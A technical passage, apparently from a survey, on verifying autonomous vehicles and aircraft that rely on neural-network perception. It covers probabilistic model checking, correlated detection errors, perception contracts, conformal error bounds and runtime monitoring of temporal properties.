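In the taxiing model, "off" means more than 8 metres from the centreline. A second query covers headings more than 35 degrees off course. The time limit is essential because every state in this model has some route to one of the two errors, so the plane is certain to reach one given unlimited time.

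PRISM takes less than a tenth of a second for a horizon of 30, and the model is small enough to work out the first few steps by hand. Starting from the centreline, the plane takes at least three control steps to leave the taxiway. The most likely way is an unnecessary right turn (probability 0.266) followed by two failures to correct it (0.199 and 0.172). This sequence has a probability of 0.0091, and the equivalent route on the left adds less than 0.0001. The published transition probabilities therefore imply a risk of about 0.9% of leaving the taxiway within three steps.

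### The run-time guard

Păsăreanu and colleagues also modelled a *run-time guard*, a check that rejects pictures the network is likely to misread. They had extracted rules from the network that link patterns of neuron activity to errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If a picture matches a rule, the system discards it and takes another. After ten rejections in a row, the system stops and goes to a safe state.

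The guard accepted 82.1% of the pictures. On these pictures, the network's accuracy was 76% for heading, up from 70%, and 65.8% for position, up from 62.4%. These modest gains more than halve the three-step risk, from 0.9% to 0.4%, because leaving the taxiway takes several errors and the guard makes each error less likely.

The model may also greatly understate the abort rate, because it assumes that each new picture has an independent 17.9% chance of rejection. Under that assumption, the probability of ten rejections in a row is about 3 in 100 million. But pictures taken moments apart show almost the same scene. If darkness caused the first rejection, it will probably cause the next nine, so the abort rate could be far closer to 17.9%.

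The counts come from a sample, so Păsăreanu and colleagues used the tool FACT to compute confidence intervals for the final probabilities. FACT could handle only three control steps within a two-hour limit, and only after they left out transitions that never occurred in the data, such as estimating "right" for a plane heading left. Zero cases in 2,101 pictures is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.14%. For one query, they could compare the two versions on a shorter horizon, and including these transitions changed the interval very little.

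### Counting the errors that matter to the property

In an example from the 2021 paper by Badithela and colleagues, a car must stop beside a pavement if a pedestrian is there, and must not stop otherwise. The invented detector labels a pedestrian correctly with probability 10/15, as another object with probability 2/15, and as nothing with probability 3/15. At the highest starting speed, the car has to slow down at every step to stop in time. Either of the first two labels makes it slow down during the first nine steps, but the last step requires the correct label:

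$$\left(\tfrac{12}{15}\right)^9\times\tfrac{10}{15}\approx 0.09$$

(The paper misplaces the decimal point and gives 0.895.) A detector that is right two thirds of the time therefore stops the car correctly in 9% of runs. Tuning the detector to miss fewer pedestrians makes the car more likely to stop for them, but also more likely to stop unnecessarily.

A single confusion matrix also averages over distance, although distant pedestrians are harder to detect than near ones. *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2023) therefore uses a separate matrix for each 10-metre range of distance. The paper tests YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, on street images from the public nuScenes dataset. At low speeds, separating the matrices by distance roughly doubled the computed probability that the car satisfied its requirements.

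They also changed the matrix to count pictures instead of individual pedestrians, because a car that has to stop for a group needs to detect only that somebody is there, not every person. Within 10 metres, YOLOv3 found 31 of 152 pedestrians (20%). It recognised 22 of the 81 pictures in which pedestrians were the only nearby objects (27%). Counting by picture therefore gave higher probabilities of success for the same detector and the same car.

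Even for the slowest car, the probabilities of success were only around 20%. Badithela and colleagues attribute this partly to the detector, which used a single camera and had not been trained on nuScenes, and partly to their model, which did not track objects from one picture to the next. With randomly generated matrices in which the detector found more than 99% of pedestrians, the probability of success was close to 1.

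### Errors that come in runs

The chains described so far draw a new error at every step that doesn't depend on the previous one, except through the state of the vehicle. This independence assumption can change the computed probability of violation by several orders of magnitude. Suppose a detector misses an obstacle in one picture out of ten, and a car crashes if the detector misses the obstacle in all five pictures of a critical stretch. If the errors are independent, the probability of a crash is $0.1^5$, or 0.00001. If they are fully correlated, so that the detector misses the obstacle in all five pictures or in none, the probability is 0.1.

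A confusion matrix can't distinguish these cases, because the miss rate is 0.1 in both. The table adds two cases in between, again with an average miss rate of 0.1:

| How the misses are related | All five missed | At least one missed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.00001 | 0.41 |
| Miss rate of 0.5 on one drive in nine (poor light), 0.05 on the rest | 0.0035 | 0.31 |
| After a miss, the next picture is also a miss with probability 0.8 | 0.041 | 0.18 |
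| All five pictures have the same result | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Assuming that errors are independent therefore understates the risk when a crash requires several errors in a row. When one error is enough, it overstates the risk, as the last column shows. An engineer needs to know how errors lead to a violation before treating independence as a safe simplification.

Long runs of misses matter in real designs because tracking software is meant to bridge short gaps in detection. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a scenario in which the tracker loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. At a miss rate of 0.1, the probability of 14 misses in a row is one in a hundred trillion if misses are independent, but one in ten if they are fully correlated.

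Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the test images are independent samples from a distribution that does not change over time. Badithela and colleagues also treat errors on different objects as independent, so in their class-based model the chance of missing two pedestrians is the product of the chances of missing each. They leave tracking to future work.

### Models with lighting or memory

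Later work relaxes the assumption in part. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, split the Boeing pictures into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright pictures but in only 53.87% of the dark ones. They built a chain for each condition and computed the probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far within 40 steps. The plane starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 0.9, and the figures are for the worst starting distribution that this allows:

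| Lighting | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| Drawn at random at every step | 0.307 |

The last row corresponds to using a single confusion matrix for all pictures, as the 2023 study did. This amounts to assuming that the lighting flickers between bright and dark during a trip, which doesn't happen on a real taxiway. The accuracy figures imply that about 43% of the pictures were bright. If 43% of trips were bright throughout and the rest dark, the average risk would be roughly 0.33, so the single matrix gets the average nearly right in this case. But it doesn't show that almost all the risk falls on the dark trips, or that taxiing only in bright light would cut the risk about tenfold.

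Watson and colleagues also derive a bound for lighting that changes in an unknown order. They look for a condition on the distribution of the plane's starting state. If the condition holds at the start of any 20-step stretch, the probability of an error during that stretch must be at most $\epsilon$, and the distribution over the error-free runs must still satisfy the condition at the end. The probability of an error in $k$ stretches is then at most $1-(1-\epsilon)^k$. For taxiing, they found such a condition with $\epsilon=0.306$, but the bound reaches 84% after five stretches, which is too high to be much use. They advise treating the computed probabilities with caution because the models are coarse.

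Within each lighting condition, the model still treats errors as independent once the state is known. Giving the model a memory would address this more directly. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) represents missed detections as a separate Markov chain, so a miss can persist, as in the third row of the table of misses. This chain requires the rates at which the detector switches between detecting and missing an object. The paper assumes these rates are known but notes that they may vary with weather, traffic and light. Measuring them requires labelled video, because a shuffled set of pictures doesn't show which misses followed one another.

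*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) still treats each new measurement as an independent draw, with a probability of detecting an unsafe region that depends on where the region is relative to the robot.

### Comparing a chain with complete runs

One way to find out whether an abstraction is good enough is to compare its predictions with runs of the complete system. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues did this for emergency braking in the CARLA simulator in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025), using the newer detector YOLO11 and checking the property "the distance is always above 5 metres". They first recorded 500 approaches at constant speed, which gave 181,000 labelled pictures, and divided the distances into bands.

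Each distance band was given a confidence interval for the probability of detection instead of a single number. The interval was then widened to allow for the difference in detection between the near and far ends of the band, estimated from a fitted curve. A model checker finds the lowest and highest probabilities of safety that these ranges allow. Narrower bands contain fewer pictures, which makes the confidence intervals wider, but wider bands need a larger allowance for the change in distance.

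The team then ran the complete braking system 500 times, starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. It crashed 330 times, which puts the true crash probability between 62% and 70% with 95% confidence. The ranges from their method contained this result for every band width they tried, but an abstraction built from single estimates, like the earlier ones, never did.

This is good evidence for using ranges, though it comes from one type of obstacle and one starting condition. The guarantee behind the method still assumes that detection depends only on the current state. It also assumes that the pictures are independent, but those from one approach are taken about 60 centimetres apart and look nearly alike. The 181,000 pictures therefore carry less information than the same number of independent pictures would, and the confidence intervals may be too narrow.

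### Estimating from whole runs

The 500 braking runs are an example of *statistical model checking*, which estimates the probability of a violation by simulating complete runs at random and counting those that violate the property. This method does not assume anything about how errors in successive pictures are related, because each run contains them in whatever pattern the simulator and the network produce. Only the runs have to be independent, which an engineer can ensure by randomly sampling a new scene for each one. Mitra and colleagues list VerifAI, with scenes written in Scenic, as a tool for this kind of analysis.

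Even a test without any violations gives an upper bound on the probability of violation. If that probability is $p$, then $n$ independent runs all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. For $p=0.01$ and $n=300$, this is 0.049. So if 300 runs pass, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that $p$ is below about 1%. In general, the 95% bound is close to $3/n$.

The bound applies only to the distribution of scenes that produced the runs. The runs must be random draws from that distribution, so 300 passes on scenes chosen by a falsification tool do not justify the same bound. The engineer must also choose the number of runs in advance, and anyone who repairs the system after each failure can't count the earlier passes toward the new version.

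Statistical model checking, which relies on random runs, can't cover a model that leaves some choices open. Watson and colleagues note that it is unsuitable for their bound on lighting in any order, because the order has no probability distribution to sample from.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) compares accident risks for assumed perception-failure probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and the risk is visibly greater with the first. Showing by sampling that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million. *Importance sampling* can reduce this number by simulating dangerous scenes more often than they would normally occur. It then weights each run by how likely its scene is under the intended distribution relative to the sampling distribution.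 This works only if the sampling includes all the important ways to fail.

A Markov chain can give a violation probability of one in a million from a few thousand pictures because it multiplies error rates over successive steps. Before relying on such a probability, an engineer would need evidence from video that the errors are as independent as the multiplication requires.

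## What must perception deliver for the property to hold?

A probability computed from error rates depends on how the errors follow one another. An engineer can avoid this dependence by working out which errors the rest of the car can tolerate, in any order, and then checking whether perception makes only those errors.

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 10 metres per second, and ten times a second a network uses a new picture to estimate the distance to the obstacle. At the first estimate of 20 metres or less, the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared until it stops, which takes 10 metres. For the distance to stay above 5 metres, the car must start braking while it is still more than 15 metres away. Suppose also that no estimate is wrong by more than 4 metres. The car moves 1 metre between pictures, so it takes one picture when it is more than 15 and at most 16 metres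 away. The estimate from that picture is at most 20 metres, so the car brakes in time. If an earlier estimate triggers the brakes, the car stops further away.

This proof covers every perception module with an error of at most 4 metres, whatever network is inside. It is an example of *assume-guarantee reasoning*. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, write the rule as

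$$\frac{\langle A,\,M_1,\,P\rangle\qquad \langle true,\,M_2,\,A\rangle}{\langle true,\,M_1\,\|\,M_2,\,P\rangle}$$

Here $M_1$ is the controller and the dynamics, $M_2$ is the camera and the network, $P$ is the property and $A$ is the condition on perception. The first premise means that $M_1$ satisfies $P$ in any system where $A$ holds. The second means that the actual perception module meets $A$. Together they imply that the whole car satisfies $P$. The first premise involves only a few variables, and ordinary verification tools can often prove it. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a formal proof of the second infeasible, because it would need a model of the camera and everything in front of it.

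### Contracts fitted to data

A limit of 4 metres everywhere is stricter than the car needs, since an error of 10 metres does no harm when the obstacle is 60 metres away. A *perception contract* lets the limit vary. It is a function $M$ that gives, for each true state $s$, the set $M(s)$ of estimates that perception may return. It has to meet two requirements:

- *Conformance*: in every state and under every environmental condition considered, the real estimate lies in $M(s)$.
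- *Correctness*: the system satisfies the property even if perception returns any estimate from $M(s)$ at each step.

Conformance is easier to establish when a contract allows larger sets of estimates, but correctness is then harder to prove. Mitra and colleagues point out that neural-network verification tools cannot prove conformance, because a contract relates the estimate to the true state, which is not an input to the network.

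Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, took the centre of each set of allowed estimates from data and the set's size from the safety requirement. They divided the states of a simulated lane-keeping car into cells by sideways position and heading. In each cell, they fitted a linear function to the network's estimates from at least 300 pictures, so that the centre would reflect any consistent bias. They then computed how far an estimate could lie from the centre before the controller's response broke the requirement, and set the radius just below that distance.

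A contract built this way is correct by construction, but real estimates may fall outside it. With the finest division, 160 cells, more than 90% of estimates fell inside the contract in several cells, but very few did near the centre of the lane. Hsieh and colleagues had required that a combined measure of position and heading error never grow from one step to the next. A car that is exactly centred and straight has zero error, so even a slightly wrong estimate makes the error grow, and the permitted radius shrinks to zero. Low conformance there reflects an overly strict proof requirement, since those are the safest positions on the road. Hsieh and colleagues found the same pattern with a robot that drives between rows of corn.

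### Finding safe light for a landing

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, fitted the contract first and then checked whether it was safe. Their main example is a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. A network finds key points on the runway, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and angles. The aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway. The brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun can vary. The procedure is:

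1. Sample pictures across the states and lighting conditions, and fit a contract that contains a chosen share of the estimates, here at least 90%.
2. Compute the reachable set with the contract in place of perception.
3. If the set stays inside the boxes, report the lighting conditions as safe.
4. If at some moment the set lies entirely outside its box, report a counterexample.
5. Otherwise, split the set of starting states, remove the lighting conditions that cause the largest errors, and repeat.

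After 12 rounds of refinement, the procedure found an irregularly shaped set of safe conditions. When the sun was 14 to 23 degrees from the runway direction, near-normal ambient light was unsafe because glare hid the key points, but dimmer ambient light was safe because the sun compensated for the dimness. Testing brightness and sun angle separately could have missed this interaction. In simulation, all 30 landings under the safe conditions met the requirement, and 8 of 10 under the removed conditions violated it.

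The final contract contained 92.4% of about 40,000 sampled estimates. To bound the true share $p$ from the measured share $\hat p$, Li and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$p\ \ge\ \hat p-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For $n=40{,}000$ and $\delta=0.001$, the margin is 0.9 percentage points, so $p$ is at least 91.5%. The inequality strictly applies only to a contract chosen before the samples are drawn, and this method fits the contract to the same samples, but with so many samples this probably makes little difference.

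A more serious problem is that the proof needs every estimate during a landing to lie inside the contract. In the 30 test landings, 410 of 30,000 estimates fell outside it, an average of about 14 per landing. The proof's premise was therefore often false, yet every aircraft landed safely, and all but one stayed within the computed reachable sets. This is probably because the sets allow for the worst permitted error at every step, which leaves room for a few larger errors. Thirty safe simulated landings are encouraging, but they cannot rule out that almost 10% of landings would be unsafe.

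### Deriving the weakest condition

Păsăreanu and colleagues derive the condition on perception without any data about the network. They model the controller and the dynamics as a system with finitely many states, and let perception return any estimate at any time. They first check that the system is safe with perfect perception. Their algorithm then works backwards from the error state and forbids only the estimates that lead there.

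The result is the *weakest assumption*, which a perception module meets if and only if the whole system satisfies the property. The 4-metre test is different, because a module that fails it may still be safe in the car. For the braking car, the weakest assumption is that at least one picture taken more than 15 metres away produces an estimate of 20 metres or less.

A network that always reports 3 metres also meets this condition, because the property does not require the car to make progress.

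Păsăreanu and colleagues applied the method to an aircraft taxiing system and found that the assumptions were small enough for people to read, even when the network had many possible outputs. Engineers can also extract requirements for single estimates from the assumptions and use those requirements to train and test the network. The "if and only if" holds for the finite model, which treats all positions within a cell as the same.

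### An error bound with a stated probability

*Conformal prediction* turns a set of measured errors into a bound that a new error will stay below with a chosen probability. Take $N$ recorded runs, note the largest perception error in each, and sort these numbers from smallest to largest as $z_{(1)},\dots,z_{(N)}$. To allow a failure probability of $\alpha$, the bound is

$$\eta=z_{(k)},\qquad k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

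where the brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose an engineer records 19 approaches, and the three largest errors are 2.8, 3.1 and 4.6 metres. For 90% confidence, $k$ is $20\times 0.9=18$, so the bound is the 18th smallest error, 3.1 metres. The braking car tolerates 4 metres, so it satisfies its property with probability at least 90%. For 95%, $k$ is 19 and the bound is 4.6 metres, which is too large for the proof. For 99%, $k$ is 20, but there are only 19 errors, so the method gives no finite bound, and the engineer would need at least 99 approaches to get one.

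The method assumes that the old runs and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the runs is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the lowest 18. The method does not assume that the errors follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution.

Pictures within a run are not exchangeable, because they show the obstacle getting closer. Taking the largest error in each run avoids this, since only the runs have to be exchangeable. The 90% is also an average over all kinds of runs. If one run in ten happens at night and the error exceeds the bound on every night run, the guarantee still holds.

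### Why one bound for all states is too loose

If the network's distance estimate can be off by up to 12 metres when the obstacle is far away but by at most 2 metres when it is within 20 metres, a single error bound has to be 12 metres. The proof then fails because it must allow for a car that starts braking only 8 metres from the obstacle. With a separate bound for each range, the proof succeeds, since the large errors occur only at distances where they are harmless. In a reachability calculation, an oversized bound also enlarges the computed set of reachable states at every step.

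Using a separate bound for each time step requires many recorded runs. To keep the total failure probability over 90 steps at 5%, the usual method allows each step a failure probability of 5%/90, or about 0.06%. A finite bound then requires at least 1,799 runs.

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, divide the states into regions instead. For each region, they take the largest error made there in each run and use these maxima to compute a conformal bound $\eta_i$ with its own failure probability $\alpha_i$. If these probabilities add up to $\alpha$, all the bounds hold throughout a run with probability at least $1-\alpha$. A verifier then computes reachable sets, using the bound for whichever region the system is in. A search procedure chooses the region boundaries and can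 also set the $\alpha_i$. It gives most weight to regions the system visits often and to early steps, where excess error has the most time to grow.

The tests used two simulated systems, each with 4,000 runs and a target of 95%. In Mountain Car, a standard machine-learning exercise, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and a network estimates its position from a blurred picture. In the other system, a model racing car takes a corner using laser distance measurements. The comparison method uses bounds that vary with time.

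| System and bounds | Total size of reachable sets | Test runs within the bounds | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, 2 regions | 9.845 | 95.1% | 116 hours |
| Mountain Car, 7 regions | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Mountain Car, bounds by time | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Racing car, 9 regions | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 213 hours |
| Racing car, bounds by time | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 196 hours |

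For Mountain Car, setting bounds for each of seven state regions made the reachable sets 21% smaller than bounds by time did, but verification took five times as long. With two regions, the results were much worse than with bounds by time. For the racing car, the two methods gave reachable sets of almost the same size. The region bounds contained more of the test runs, but they raised the distance to the wall that the verifier could guarantee only from 20.0 to 21.0 centimetres.

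Geng and colleagues used one group of runs to choose the regions and another to compute the bounds. Bounds computed from the same runs used to choose the regions would tend to be too small.

### Computing the worst errors exactly

Once there is a bound on the error, someone has to prove that the system tolerates it. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, compute the worst case directly. Let $l(x)$ be the distance from state $x$ to the nearest failure state, and negative inside the failure set. For each state, the method computes the lowest value of $l$ that any permitted sequence of errors can force before the time limit $T$. In small time steps, the calculation is roughly

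$$V(x,T)=l(x),\qquad V(x,t)=\min\Big\{l(x),\ \min_{e}V\big(x'_e,\,t+\Delta t\big)\Big\}$$

where $x'_e$ is the next state if the controller receives $x+e$ instead of $x$. The number $V$ is the lowest robustness value of "the system always stays out of the failure set" over all permitted errors. Unlike falsification, the calculation finds this minimum for every starting state on a grid.

Lin and colleagues analysed an aircraft that taxies at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the centreline for 20 seconds. They set bounds on the perception error to cover a chosen share of the errors on test images. Starting from the centreline, the aircraft was safe with bounds that covered up to 99.68% of the errors. It was unsafe with bounds that covered 99.7%, but changing the controller's settings made it safe again. How accurate perception must be therefore depends on the controller,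 and adjusting the controller may be easier than improving the network.

The 99.68% applies to single pictures, and a 20-second run at ten pictures a second contains 200 of them. If errors were independent, 47% of runs would include at least one error outside the bounds. A conformal bound on the largest error in a run avoids this problem because it applies to the whole run.

In a second study, a rover drives in the dark, and its position error can grow by 0.1 metres in each direction for every second since it last switched on its headlights. Simulating 10,000 random error sequences from each starting state missed many unsafe states that the exact calculation found. In a simplified version of the task, a verifier that propagates sets of states forward in time declared unsafe a region 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the exact calculation did.

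The grid grows quickly with the number of state variables. The taxiing problem has three variables and about a million grid points, and each further variable would multiply that number by about 100. Li and colleagues' looser method could handle a racing drone with 12 variables. The calculation is also exact only for simple controllers, and only up to the resolution of the grid. Lin and colleagues had to use bounds on the output of the rover's neural-network controller, which made the result more conservative.

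### When conditions change

The proof about the controller and the dynamics remains valid at dusk, but the evidence that perception meets its contract may not. The Boeing taxiing network was much less accurate on dark images than on bright ones, so a contract fitted in bright light could easily fail in the dark. Once perception breaks its contract, the proof provides no information about safety, and Watson and colleagues note that contracts cannot quantify how safe the system then is.

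Li and colleagues state that their guarantee makes sense only if conditions in deployment have the same distribution as those sampled. Conformal bounds have the same requirement. Geng and colleagues describe the blurred pictures in Mountain Car as a test under changed conditions, because the network had not trained on blur. But the runs used to set the bounds were also blurred, so the experiment shows only that calibration can make up for a network's unfamiliarity with blur. It does not test whether the bounds still hold if conditions change after calibration. A new controller can also invalidate the bounds, because it may take the system to states where perception is worse.

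Collecting data for every condition is difficult because each picture needs a label with the true state. Mitra and colleagues point out that these labels are easy to get in simulation but expensive in the real world. A contract may therefore describe perception better in a simulator than on a road.

Two lines of work make the second premise less brittle. Pacti, a tool that Mitra and colleagues review, derives a contract that permits occasional errors as long as the system still satisfies its property with a chosen minimum probability. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) adds an offline test after the proof to check whether the guarantee holds in the setting where the system will operate. The test can reveal a mismatch before deployment, but it requires data from that setting.

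### Checking a contract without the true state

It would be useful for a car to check its own contract while driving, but testing whether an estimate lies in $M(s)$ requires the true state $s$, and the car normally has only the estimate. Sometimes a second, more accurate sensor can supply $s$.

Another way is to reverse the contract. For an estimate $\hat s$, the *preimage* is the set of true states that could have produced it:

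$$M^{-1}(\hat s)=\{\,s:\ \hat s\in M(s)\,\}$$

If the error is at most 4 metres, an estimate of 21 metres means the true distance is between 17 and 25 metres. This range is the estimate's preimage, and the car can act as if the worst distance in it were true. Mitra and colleagues describe a study that used preimages in this way to recover from danger during operation. This method handles uncertainty within the contract but does not reliably detect a breach. If the network estimates 60 metres when the obstacle is 10 metres away, the preimage runs from 56 to 64 metres and the car carries on. A program could catch some breaches by checking whether any possible motion connects one preimage to the next.

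Păsăreanu and colleagues instead derive a weakest assumption that refers only to the estimates. Suppose a car starts two or three cells from an obstacle. It moves one cell closer each time perception reports "clear" and stops permanently at the first report of "obstacle". An assumption that could refer to the car's true position would need to forbid "clear" only in the last cell before the obstacle. An assumption based only on the estimates must also prevent a collision from the nearer start, where a second "clear" would cause one, so it permits only one "clear".

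This check stays valid however inaccurate the network is, provided that the model of the car is right and the program can stop the car before a forbidden estimate reaches the controller. But it also raises false alarms, since a car that really started three cells away could have safely moved twice. Păsăreanu and colleagues use the network's measured error rates to calculate how often such a program would intervene, so that developers can judge whether the restriction is acceptable.

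## How are temporal properties checked while a system runs?

A program that stops a car before a forbidden estimate reaches the controller has to judge each event as it arrives, when the rest of the trace does not exist yet. Such a program is an online monitor. It has only the beginning of the trace, the *prefix*, and its verdict depends on what could still follow. For a prefix $\sigma$ and a formula $\varphi$, the verdict is

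$$\begin{cases}\text{violated} & \text{if } \sigma\tau\not\models\varphi \text{ for every continuation } \tau\\ \text{satisfied} & \text{if } \sigma\tau\models\varphi \text{ for every continuation } \tau\\ \text{not yet known} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The first two verdicts are final, because no later event can change them.

### One formula, event by event

Take the requirement that a car stop within 4 seconds and stay more than 5 metres from the obstacle until it does. With distance $d$ and speed $v$, that is $(d>5)\,\mathbf{U}_{[0,4]}\,(v=0)$. The monitor receives one sample a second and asks up to three questions about each:

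1. Is the speed zero? If so, the formula is satisfied.
2. If not, is the distance 5 metres or less? If so, the formula is violated.
3. If not, has the deadline arrived? If so, the formula is violated. Otherwise the monitor shortens the deadline by a second and waits.

| Time | Distance | Speed | Formula that remains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m | 10 m/s | $(d>5)\,\mathbf{U}_{[0,3]}\,(v=0)$ | not yet known |
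| 1 s | 12 m | 6 m/s | $(d>5)\,\mathbf{U}_{[0,2]}\,(v=0)$ | not yet known |
| 2 s | 7 m | 3 m/s | $(d>5)\,\mathbf{U}_{[0,1]}\,(v=0)$ | not yet known |
| 3 s | 6 m | 0 m/s | none | satisfied |

If the last sample had been 4 metres at 2 metres per second, the verdict would have been "violated". The monitor doesn't need to store the samples, because the remaining formula contains all the information from them that can still affect the verdict.

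If a property has no deadline, a monitor can never reach some verdicts about it. It can find "the distance is always above 5 metres" violated but never satisfied, and "the car eventually stops" satisfied but never violated. It can reach neither verdict on "whenever there is an obstacle, the brakes eventually come on". It can't report a violation because the brakes might still come on, and it can't report satisfaction because they might fail to come on for a later obstacle.

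The monitor in *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) enforces a rule during a run only if some prefix of a run can establish that the rule is broken. It checks the other rules after the run has ended.

The definition counts every continuation that the formula's variables allow, including physically impossible ones. Suppose a car is 8 metres from an obstacle, travelling towards it at 10 metres per second, and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It needs 6.25 metres to stop, so even with full braking it will end up 1.75 metres from the obstacle. The monitor for "the distance is always above 5 metres" still returns "not yet known" for about another third of a second, until the distance has fallen to 5 metres.

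### Predicting the rest of the trace

An earlier warning requires some knowledge of how the system's state changes. In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022) use a neural network trained on recorded runs to predict the states that follow the prefix. The monitor appends these predicted states to the prefix and computes the robustness value $\rho(\hat x)$ of the combined trajectory $\hat x$.

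The prediction may be too optimistic, so the monitor needs a safety margin. Lindemann and colleagues take recorded runs that the network did not train on, cut each at the same moment, and compute how far the predicted robustness value exceeded the true one:

$$R^{(i)}=\rho(\hat x^{(i)})-\rho(x^{(i)})$$

Conformal prediction turns these numbers into a bound $C$ that a new run's excess will stay below with probability at least $1-\delta$. The true value is then at least $\rho(\hat x)-C$, so the monitor clears the run if $\rho(\hat x)>C$. For example, if $C$ is 1.8 metres, the monitor clears a run whose predicted trace satisfies the property by 2.5 metres. It does not clear a run with a predicted margin of 1.5 metres because it lacks the guarantee, but that run may still satisfy the property.

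The probability $1-\delta$ refers to all runs, not just those the monitor clears. With $\delta=0.05$, the monitor wrongly clears at most 5% of all runs on average. These mistakes could make up about one in 18 cleared runs if the monitor clears 90% of all runs, and up to half if it clears only 10%.

Lindemann and colleagues also describe an *indirect* method, which bounds the prediction error at each future moment and then computes the worst robustness value within those bounds. It shows which part of a formula may be violated, which could help a planner choose another route. But like the separate perception-error bounds for each time step, it needs many recorded runs. For 200 moments and $\delta=0.05$, it needs at least 3,999, compared with 19 for the direct method.

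They tested both methods on a simulated F-16 fighter performing a manoeuvre to avoid hitting the ground. At 2.3 seconds into each run, the monitor predicted whether the altitude would stay at or above 750 metres for the next two seconds. They used 1,520 runs for training, 5,680 to calculate the margin and 100 for testing. The direct method's bound held in 96 of the 100 test runs, close to the guaranteed 95%. No run that either method predicted would satisfy the property went on to violate it.

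The second test used two neural-network controllers that steer a car through a long left turn in the CARLA simulator. The property required the car to stay within 2.25 metres of the lane centre after the first 10 seconds. With 200 runs for setting the margin, only the direct method was practical. The bound held in 95 of 100 test runs for each controller. The monitor wrongly cleared one run of the first controller and none of the second.

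These counts support the guarantee but don't show how useful the monitor is, because a monitor that never cleared anything wouldn't make mistakes either. The monitor also received the true altitude and lane position from the simulator.

Like the conformal bounds on perception error, the margin is valid only if the monitored run comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) addresses the case where the distribution has changed. No margin computed from old runs stays valid under an arbitrary change, so a guarantee under shift has to assume a limit on how different the new runs are, and an engineer has to justify that limit for the road in question.

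### Checking perception against itself

A car on the road usually has no second source for the true state of its surroundings, but a program can still check whether the perception system's outputs are consistent with each other. If a detector reports a pedestrian with high confidence in one frame and nothing in the next, one of the two outputs is probably wrong, and the program can detect the inconsistency without determining which.

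STL is awkward for such statements, because its formulas refer to a fixed set of signals while the list of detected objects changes with every picture. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, therefore introduced *spatio-temporal perception logic*. Its formulas can range over "every object in this picture", remember an object while moving to a later picture, and ask whether the boxes drawn around two objects overlap. Simplified, one of their requirements is

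$$\mathbf{G}\,\forall o\,\big(confident(o)\wedge inside(o)\wedge \mathbf{X}\,gone(o)\ \rightarrow\ occluded(o)\big)$$

Here $inside(o)$ means that object $o$ is not near the frame's border. The formula requires that if a confidently detected object away from the border is gone in the next frame, another object has hidden it. Object $o$ counts as hidden if its box overlaps another object's box in the current frame or in the move to the next one. At 25 frames a second, a monitor can report a violation 0.04 seconds after the frame in which the object was last seen.

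Hekmatnejad and colleagues ran this check on 21 recordings from KITTI, a public collection of driving data, using human annotators' labels in place of a detector's output. In 17 of the recordings, they found that the annotators had marked objects as "largely occluded" inconsistently. In one recording of 390 pictures, the program found three such cases in under two seconds. The result matters to developers because they train and score detectors on these labels, but it doesn't measure any detector's error rate.

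They also applied their formulas to the output of a real detector, SqueezeDet, on six consecutive KITTI images. A requirement that an object keep its class failed in the third image, where the detector's label for a cyclist changed to pedestrian. Similar inconsistencies preceded the fatal Uber crash in Tempe.

Another formula requires that an approaching car was already present, further away, in the previous frame. A pair of frames from nuScenes violated it, which revealed, one frame late, that the annotations had left a car out of the first frame. The car was visible to the camera in both frames, but no laser points had hit it in the first.

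These formulas test only consistency, so a detector that never reports a pedestrian passes them. They can also raise false alarms. For example, when a cyclist disappears behind a wall, a detector that recognises only cars, cyclists and pedestrians reports no object that could have hidden the cyclist.

The checks also require more computation as formulas refer to more objects at once. With five objects in a picture and three object variables in a formula, there are 125 combinations to check. Hekmatnejad and colleagues check finished recordings and identify a part of the logic for which checking time grows only polynomially. The tool *PerceMon* (2021) checks formulas in a related logic while the perception system runs.

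### Tool calls as events

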